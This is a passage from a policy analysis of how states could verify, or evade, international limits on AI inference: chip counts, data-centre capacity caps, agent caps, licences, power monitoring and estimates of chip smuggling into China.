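The main proposals differ widely, partly because they are designed to check different things. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work on verification in March 2026. The *Summary* says that inspections could begin almost immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. This would confirm how many chips a site had, but not how many agents those chips were running. MIRI considers it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, though this may be manageable if a few secure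 data centres hold all the copies.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

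The low-trust draft sets a requirement that states be able to install its system within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, but it also lists many unsolved engineering problems. Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical layers, which they expect states will be able to get around until researchers make substantial progress. They see whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as the options available at short notice.

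The proposals also disagree about existing chips. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing, a security feature of some leading AI chips that keeps data private while the chip processes it, could be rolled out quickly. Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current versions, and the low-trust author thinks researchers should largely give up on making advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. For an agreement between the United States and China, the sceptics have the better case, because each country would have to rely on chips that the other might have designed or tampered with. Between allies, the existing features might be good enough.

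None of these timetables includes the search for undeclared data centres. The low-trust author agrees that this problem has to be solved first and considers it more political than technical.

Practical tests have begun on a small scale. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying network taps and has done early experiments on wiping chips' memory. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, that used confidential computing for safety tests. The partners were cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence of how the technology would perform against a government trying to break it.

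## Which of these limits would hold against a state that wants to evade them?

A government that signs a limit on AI deployment intending to break it has options that a company lacks. It can run its own data centres, order its companies to falsify their records, issue genuine documents to fake customers and keep inspectors out of military bases. A cap on data-centre capacity would hold up best against such a government, because other states can find large sites without its help. Limits on customers, uses, agents and identities depend mostly on records that the government could control.

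### Twenty mechanisms against twelve opponents

The most systematic assessment of this problem is Ansari's, which rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify the evidence from monitoring, and seven enforce limits, for example through rate limits or an off switch.

Ansari first rated how ready each mechanism is. Fifteen were rated currently deployable, meaning a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Two were rated near-term, meaning engineers could finish them in two or three years, and two need research that would take five to ten years. One, metering the energy used by each request, was rated speculative because it exists only as an academic idea. "Deployable" is a low bar, since a regulator may not be able to trust the results of a technology that a provider uses for billing.

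Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of opponent, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles. A developer trains the model, a deployer runs it, a user sends it requests, and a fine-tuner retrains it to remove its safeguards. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against each opponent.

| Role | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
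|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The counts for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because Ansari judged that many of the mechanisms don't apply to them. A state that runs its own inference is a high-capability deployer. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against such a deployer and three as partial: attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits.

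### How far to trust the ratings

These ratings are structured judgements, not experimental results. Ansari relied on four AI providers' own documentation, searched it by keyword instead of reading all of it, and chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt.

An engineer with no earlier involvement in the work independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The engineer's ratings matched the original ones on five. They differed by one step on signed tool calls and on showing a model's reasoning to inspectors, and the engineer was more cautious both times. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.74 when small disagreements count less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements count equally. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

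The seven mechanisms the engineer judged happen to include all three that Ansari rates partial against a state, but the engineer judged only whether they were ready, not whether a state could evade them. Ansari alone filled in the 240 ratings against opponents, and some look odd, because a company with more resources should be at least as hard to control as one with fewer. Ansari rates token accounting inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partial against a medium-capability one, and rates attestation partial against the first but adequate against the second.

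These details don't change the result for states, because most of the mechanisms work through a commercial platform, and a state can run its models somewhere else.

### Does a state need anyone else's platform?

Ansari classes rate limits as partial because a state that ran its own inference would still have to go through a commercial platform "to reach commercial scale". This is doubtful, because a state that wants half a million agents to look for software flaws doesn't need commercial customers. If it did want them, it could set up its own platform and choose the limits. Ansari rates licences and account checks inadequate because a state can self-host, and the same reasoning applies to rate limits.

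A state that lacked either the model or the chips would need a foreign platform. If it wanted a closed foreign model and couldn't steal the parameters, it would have to buy tokens, which the seller could ration. But Ansari also considers rate limits only a partial defense against a user with a state's resources. Such a user could spread its purchases over many accounts.

China, for example, is short of chips and rents some abroad. If renting adds about 60% to its advanced AI computing, as in the reports mentioned earlier, rented chips make up about three-eighths of the total. Foreign suppliers could ration or cut off that part, but they would have no control over the rest.

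So rate limits deserve a "partial" against a state that depends on foreign suppliers and an "inadequate" against one that doesn't. The second rating would bring the number of inadequate mechanisms to eighteen. The other two partial ratings are also generous if the mechanisms are meant to limit scale. Ansari gives them because even a state would find it hard to forge a cryptographic signature without compromising the signing keys. But a state that wanted to run extra agents could run them unsigned.

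### What inspectors could confirm

The table compares the five limits for a state that has its own chips and models.

| Limit | What the state would declare | What an inspector could confirm | What the state could hide | Access that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Customers of its cloud and model companies, and their purchases | That bills match the hours the chips ran | Agencies posing as businesses; chips it uses itself | Full billing records and a list of every provider's chips |
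| Use-based licences | Licences granted, with purposes and quantities | Which model handled a sample of requests | The real purpose | Prompts and answers; interviews with staff |
| Agent caps | Agents or tokens at each operator | Roughly how much a monitored site produced | Agents reported as one; work that never leaves the site | Network taps and a full account of the chips' time |
| Agent identity | Credentials issued and cancelled | That a credential is genuine | Copies sharing a credential; agents with none | Login records from the services that agents use |
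| Capacity caps | Every data centre and its maximum load | The load at declared sites | Small sites; AI chips in buildings declared for other work | Utility data and visits at short notice |

Customer identification is the easiest limit for a state to evade, because cloud providers would check customers against the state's own registries. A government could register a translation company, give its directors real passports and have it rent 10,000 chips for the intelligence service. An inspector who compared the company's bills with its chip-hours would find nothing wrong.

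Agent identity has the same flaw, since a state could issue itself a million valid credentials. Its agents would still need credentials that foreign banks and telephone companies accepted, so other states would see some of what the agents did.

Inspectors enforcing a use-based licence could read every word and still misjudge the purpose of the work. A search for flaws in widely used software looks much the same whether the government plans to fix them or exploit them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. Those methods suit a complete ban better than a licence that allows the same activity for some purposes. Better monitoring equipment wouldn't solve the problem of judging purpose either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted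 Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but leaves it to others to determine which work is allowed.

A cap on agents is easier to check if the parties set it in tokens, because inspectors could then compare the declared total with the site's traffic and the time its chips spent running. A meter built into each chip would help a great deal, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such meters among the mechanisms that are most needed for a treaty and least developed. It recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than hardware that prevents it.

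Outsiders can't learn much from a state's public AI services about whether it is complying with any of these four limits. Baker and colleagues point out that these services wouldn't reveal disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or research inside a laboratory. Wasil and colleagues likewise conclude that national technical means are poor at identifying violations in software.

### How large a site could stay hidden

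A capacity cap would be harder to evade because a large data centre is hard to disguise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container.

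This figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but none of this accounts for deliberate concealment. With concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. A state might also try putting chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale needed to train frontier models, but inference doesn't need one large cluster.

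Even a site too small for satellites to detect could run many coding agents. Ten megawatts would power about 2,900 GB300s. At the rate given earlier, that is enough for roughly 170,000 agents, or 1.7 million after the assumed tenfold gain.

Supply records can put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million chips that could be in a hidden cluster.

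Inspectors could realistically visit the known large sites. A 2023 estimate, probably too low even then, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kilowatts, and no existing inspectorate could visit them all.

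Inspectors would also have to check what the electricity was for. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw steady power day and night, much as AI data centres do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI chips in buildings with no other computing, because otherwise inspectors could learn little about the AI inside from a reading for the whole site. A state that agreed to this could no longer attribute an unexplained load to other computing in the building.

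### Models that need no provider

Ansari notes that an open-weight model running on a customer's own hardware has no shared monitoring system. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, but not controls outside it, such as a cloud company's power to suspend an account.

This weakens token quotas, agent caps and licences for releasing a model the most, since all three work through whoever hosts the model. Customer identification still works only where people rent their chips. Identity requirements still work at banks and other services that can refuse an agent. Capacity caps are weakened least, because chips use the same power whoever published the model, but they would affect only large operators. An electrical load of 100 kilowatts could power about 1,700 coding agents, and it wouldn't stand out because millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

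Open-weight models matter mainly for the many states that have no leading AI company. Such a state could download a model, buy or rent chips, and run many agents without a foreign developer's permission. Open-weight models change little for the United States or China, whose governments could turn to their own developers.

### Facilities that inspectors can't enter

A treaty that exempted military and intelligence sites would exempt some of the uses most likely to worry other states, such as mass searches for software flaws. But inspecting those sites could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes that states keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. This would help with large new data centres, but an intelligence agency probably wouldn't move its most secret work to a building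 with foreign inspectors.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts that arms-control treaties led the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues consider the location of AI chips less sensitive than what runs on them. A state might therefore declare the address and maximum power of a military data centre while refusing to let anyone in.

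A capacity cap could hold even if a state closed some sites to inspectors, because the parties could agree to count all the power at a closed site as AI use. A base with a 100-megawatt computing centre would use up 100 megawatts of the state's cap even if half its servers ran payroll. The state would then have a reason to admit inspectors or keep the site small. Rival states could compare the declared power with the cooling equipment and power lines visible from above.

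No similar approximation works for the other limits. Nobody outside a closed site could tell how many agents were running, what they were for or which credentials they held. Customer identification would be irrelevant, since the government would be both provider and customer.

The two governments have begun to discuss military AI, but not access to these sites. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

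### When both governments want the limit enforced

The limits are much more likely to hold if the people evading them are companies or criminals and both governments want to stop them. Ansari considers thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a low-capability user and lists seven as main tools for a national regulator, including token accounting, account checks, licences, rate limits and the off switch.

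Customer identification and token quotas would be the most useful of these limits, because most people who want a leading model have to buy access from a company that already counts their tokens. Identity requirements would help prevent fraud, and capacity caps would restrain the largest companies. Ansari rates only two of the technical mechanisms as adequate against a medium-capability deployer, so a mid-sized company with its own chips and an open-weight model could escape most of them. But a government can also search that company's offices, question its staff and fine it.

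Each government would still need to know that the other was enforcing the rules, a problem Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that states verify large data centres internationally, since intelligence agencies probably know where these are, while each state deals with its own smaller ones. A treaty body would coordinate the effort.

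Rules against money laundering offer a model for checking that domestic part. Ansari describes how countries evaluate one another's enforcement through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and how their financial intelligence units cooperate through the Egmont Group. In an AI version, American and Chinese reviewers might examine each other's regulators. They could ask how many accounts the regulator had forced companies to close, which firms it had fined and whether it had followed up on names the other side had supplied.

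Paper records of a regulator's activity may not show whether it is effective, so the reviewers could also try to break the rules themselves. An American team might pose as a Chinese start-up and try to buy more tokens than the quota allows. If providers wrongly accepted 10% of such attempts, 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. The governments would have to agree in advance that these tests were legal. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise a test from the prompts or internet addresses and enforce the quota only against the testers.

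A discovered violation would raise the question of whether the government or only a company was to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, which they should normally notice before foreigners do. If China reported an unlicensed 50-megawatt data centre before American satellites found it, that would suggest the company running it had acted alone. If China said nothing for a year, American officials would reasonably suspect that it had approved the site. Silence would be much weaker evidence of approval for a 1-megawatt site, which an honest regulator could easily miss.

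China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel could carry such reports, though the two governments would have to agree on what to report and how quickly. Researchers from both countries are already working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two states to examine what they could verify about each other's AI.

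## Can any of these limits replace a count of chips?

None of the five limits can fully replace a count of chips. A cap on data-centre capacity comes closest. The other four apply only to computing that inspectors already know about, so somebody still has to search for the rest.

A chip count limits all inference, whatever its purpose and whether the operator is a bank, an army or an AI company testing its own models. If a country has 100,000 chips and each can run at most 20 agents, the country can't run more than 2 million agents on them. (Twenty is a round assumption. The agent benchmark described earlier gave 57.5 for a GB300.) Training uses the same chips, so it leaves less capacity for agents.

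### Why the other limits depend on finding the chips

Most of the alternatives restrict a flow, such as tokens, rentals or logins. This works only if the flow can't bypass the monitored sites. Suppose a country may generate a trillion tokens a day, and its declared data centres produce exactly that many. If a hidden building produces another trillion, the country is at twice its limit, and even perfect records from the declared sites won't reveal it. To rule out a hidden building, inspectors would have to account for the country's chips, which is most of the work of counting them.

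*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a similar argument about training. With current technology, inspectors can't verify that chips aren't being misused unless they know where the chips are. Remote checks don't solve this, because an owner could refuse to install the software update that enables them.

The draft treaty covers existing chips as well as new ones, although monitoring only new chips would be easier and they will soon outnumber the existing ones. It does so because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. At 20 agents per chip, 100,000 unmonitored chips can run 2 million agents, whether they make up 10% of the world's chips or 1%.

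An exception is when only one company has the model, as with the American letter that stopped access to Claude Mythos 5. But this limits the use of one model, and customers can switch to another. It also works only if the government has power over the company.

### Ansari's substitution principle

Ansari compares the twenty mechanisms for governing inference with twenty for governing hardware. Nine have a close counterpart. Counting a customer's tokens, for example, is much like checking its bill for rented chips. Seven have no counterpart, such as filtering a model's answers. Mathematical proofs exist for both training and inference, but they work too differently for one to replace the other. The remaining three depend on evidence from the hardware:

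- Monitoring inference that is spread across several countries requires knowing where the chips are.
- Keeping inference within one country's borders requires the same information.
- Certificates showing which hardware and model produced an output require a trusted device in or beside the chip.

Ansari's substitution principle concerns the nine mechanisms with close counterparts. A regulator can apply one of them to either training or inference and get comparable coverage if most of the activity it cares about happens at the stage it regulates, and if developers have limited ability to swap training for inference. If either condition fails, the activity can move to the unregulated stage, and the three mechanisms that depend on hardware become more important.

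A limit on inference would probably fail the second condition. A developer could spend more on training to get a model that needs less inference for each task, which reverses the trade-off described at the start. A chip cap covers both training and inference, so the developer would gain much less by shifting from one to the other.

This supports using hardware limits, but it doesn't prove the dependence argument. Ansari's principle is about moving work between training and inference, while a state with a hidden data centre moves work to another place, which it could do even if training and inference couldn't be swapped. Ansari's finding that states can avoid most controls by running their own models is more relevant.

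Location tracking might not find a hidden chip either, because it works only if the chip responds to the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates location checks based on signal delays as near-term, but versions that strongly resist tampering as needing more research. It also rates a registry of advanced chips as near-term. With a registry, inspectors would at least know which chips to ask for.

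### Is electricity an exception?

A state can observe a large data centre from outside without knowing how many chips it contains, so a capacity cap depends less on counting chips. It is unclear whether this also works for small sites.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines how to find as few as 16 hidden H100s from their effect on the American power grid. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical households. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of them use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six drew power as steadily as chips running around the clock would. A hidden cluster with its own electricity meter would therefore be fairly easy to pick out.

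Utilities have already done something like this. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the 16 chips.

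But BC Hydro was searching its own network for thieves. A foreign government would have to get the same data from the state it suspected, or steal it. The method also works less well if the chips share a meter with a factory or other large user. Parshall finds that inspectors would then have to visit buildings, about 30,000 a year in many scenarios, which is similar to the number of workplace safety inspections in the United States. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power.

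Inference could also be harder to spot than the training that Parshall had in mind. A hidden service for office workers would be busy during the day and quiet at night, like the offices. An operator could give a fleet of agents the same pattern by pausing them overnight, but would lose some of their output.

Electricity use can therefore be checked without relying on the state's records mainly above about 10 megawatts, where satellites can find data centres that nobody has tried to disguise. Below that, the evidence is meter readings, which the state controls. Meter readings are also an imprecise guide to computing power. Chips with the combined computing power of 16 H100s draw 26 kilowatts if they are H100s, but only about 15 kilowatts in some of NVIDIA's newer liquid-cooled servers.

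Power readings could also help inspectors find undeclared work inside a declared site. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a given power reading, but leaves open how tight such limits can be when the operator is trying to cheat.

### A worked case with two states

Suppose two rival states agree that each may run at most 1 million agents at once. Each chip can run 20 agents and draws 1.4 kilowatts, leaving out cooling and other equipment. One state declares 100,000 chips and uses half their capacity:

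100,000 × 20 × 50% = 1,000,000 agents

It also hides 10,000 chips and runs them at full capacity:

10,000 × 20 = 200,000 agents

10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW

The state is therefore running 1.2 million agents, 20% more than the agreement allows. The table shows what the other state could learn from each limit.

| Limit | What the declared figures show | Would it reveal the hidden chips? |
|---|---|---|
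| Customer identification | Everyone who rents the 100,000 chips | No, if the government uses the hidden chips itself |
| Use-based licences | Approved purposes for 1 million agents | No |
| Cap on agents | 1 million agents, exactly at the limit | No |
| Agent identity | Up to 1 million valid credentials | Only if the hidden agents use services that check credentials |
| Capacity cap of 140 MW | 140 MW, exactly at the limit | Quite possibly, if the chips are all at one site |
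| Chip inventory | 100,000 chips out of the 110,000 made or imported | Yes, if the records of production and imports are complete |

With cooling and other equipment, the hidden site would draw about 34 megawatts, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. But the state could split the chips among ten buildings that each drew 3.4 megawatts.

The state could even divide the chips into 625 groups of 16. In a country with as many large buildings as the United States, inspectors could choose at random from the 943,000 that use more than 25 kilowatts on average. If each group was in a different building and the inspectors recognised it, about 4,500 visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group, but the inspectors still wouldn't know how many more there were.

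An inventory would reveal the problem much faster. One chip in eleven is missing, so inspectors who asked to see 32 chips picked at random from a complete list would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. But if the state had smuggled in the hidden chips and they had never been on the list, inspectors would find every chip they asked to see.

The inventory also doesn't show how heavily the declared chips are used, which is a more serious weakness in this case. If the state used them at full capacity, it would add 1 million agents, five times as many as it runs on the hidden chips, without changing the number of chips.

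A chip count alone would guarantee the limit only if the states allowed no more than 50,000 chips each. The state in this example would have to give up half of its declared chips or let inspectors seal them. It might well refuse, since it may be keeping those chips for busy periods or using them for work unrelated to agents.

### What a chip count misses

A chip cap doesn't distinguish between users or uses, leaves out chips rented abroad, and allows more AI as chips and software improve.

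The same improvements make hidden chips more dangerous. After a tenfold gain in agents per chip, the 10,000 hidden chips could run 2 million agents, twice the number the agreement allows for the whole country.

The draft superintelligence treaty faces a similar problem with training. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to provide the same protection. This is a major reason the treaty would also restrict AI research.

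### How many chips does China have?

Inspectors would need a reliable starting figure, which is hard to get for China, for example. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls.

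Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on indictments and press reports of diverted chips with one based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%.

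The ends of this range differ by about 1.3 million H100s, so the estimate is too imprecise to reveal the 10,000 hidden chips in the worked example, even if each were several times as powerful as an H100.

ChinaTalk published an earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are fairly close, but both drew on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise says nobody knows whether half of chip smuggling goes undetected or 90%.

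Even one company's chips can be hard to count. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA could find only about 86,000 of them in late 2025. NVIDIA later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, though it hasn't said how many chips were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Inspectors auditing a hostile government would probably get less help than NVIDIA got from its customer.

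Like smuggling, legal sales and domestic production make China's chips hard to count. NVIDIA sold its A100 chip around the world before the United States restricted exports in 2022, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls estimates of China's share of those sales "an imprecise science". Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, but says that China's domestic chips tend to have many defects. An outsider would have to estimate both how many Ascend chips Huawei made and how many worked.

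The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states controlled this new supply, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be large, because Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it knows who owns many of the others.

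### Improving the count

Other records can reduce the uncertainty. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use this gap to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that the servers contained smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines trade data with Chinese government and company records, and finds that restricted chips also reach China through universities.

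Estimating how much power a buyer's servers would need can also raise doubts about a sale, even if the paperwork looks normal. Grunewald describes a Thai company, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Feldgoise and colleagues assessed five ways of checking where exported chips are. They consider only physical inspections and ping-based checks good enough for now. Ping-based checks measure how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and servers at known locations. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. Pings can't locate a chip that stays offline, but if a registered chip stopped responding, inspectors could ask to see it.

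### A treaty that counts chips and still needs monitoring

The superintelligence treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies heavily on a chip count. Each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. The parties would also track new chips from the factory.

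The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It wouldn't cap total inference, and countries could keep making chips and running existing models, although its governing council could limit chip production. Inspectors would use the chip count mainly to identify which sites to monitor, and the count wouldn't limit how many agents run there.

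Inspectors would start by distinguishing training from inference. MIRI's researchers think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that existing models aren't doing dangerous work. They say it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. If existing models could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, the treaty would need more invasive controls on inference.

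When the researchers drafted the treaty in 2025, they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to be a major problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which one of them published in June 2026, predicts that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time such an agreement takes effect. The treaty would then need to monitor inference from the start, using methods that are still mostly under development. As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

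### How accurate does the count have to be?

States could combine a rough chip count with limits on use inside declared sites. The count would limit how much a state could hide, and inspectors would check the number of tokens or agents at the sites they knew about. For an agent limit, the worst case would be

Most agents = agents allowed at declared sites + chips that could be hidden × agents per chip

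The table uses the limit of 1 million agents from the worked case and assumes that inspectors can enforce it at declared sites.

| Chips that could be hidden | Most agents at 20 per chip | Most agents at 200 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 million | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 21 million |

If the states could tolerate 20% more agents than the limit allows, a count that might miss 10,000 chips would be accurate enough. Once each chip could run ten times as many agents, the count could miss only 1,000 chips for the same level of assurance. A combined agreement would therefore need increasingly accurate counts, even if the limit on agents never changed.

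Sealing some of the declared chips would make the rest of the inspectors' work easier. With 50,000 chips sealed, the state in the worked case couldn't exceed 1 million agents at its declared sites, so inspectors would only have to check the seals and wouldn't need to count agents. The states would have to agree on how many agents an unsealed chip can run and seal more chips as software improved.

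Other limits could deal with what the count leaves out. Customer identification would cover chips that a state's companies rent abroad, and use-based licences could exempt harmless work or restrict particularly dangerous work. A state determined to cheat could still evade these rules, but the chip count would limit how much it gained.

### When a small deployment is dangerous

All of these limits could miss a small but dangerous deployment. MIRI's draft would exempt sixteen chips, which could run 320 agents at 20 agents per chip. That might be plenty to search one company's software for flaws.

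Small clusters can also do important research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Its author knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Parshall's later work suggests that eight H100s, which would draw about 13 kilowatts, might stand out in an ordinary house but could easily go unnoticed in a large office building.

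Many research ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers with only a small cluster would need much more computing to find out which ideas are useful. A larger cluster is easier to detect. This makes secret research harder, but it doesn't stop someone from using a finished model to cause harm.

Lowering the limit to a few chips would mean monitoring a huge number of businesses and universities. For dangers that don't require scale, it would make more sense to restrict who can use the most capable models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model, so it wouldn't help with open-weight models.
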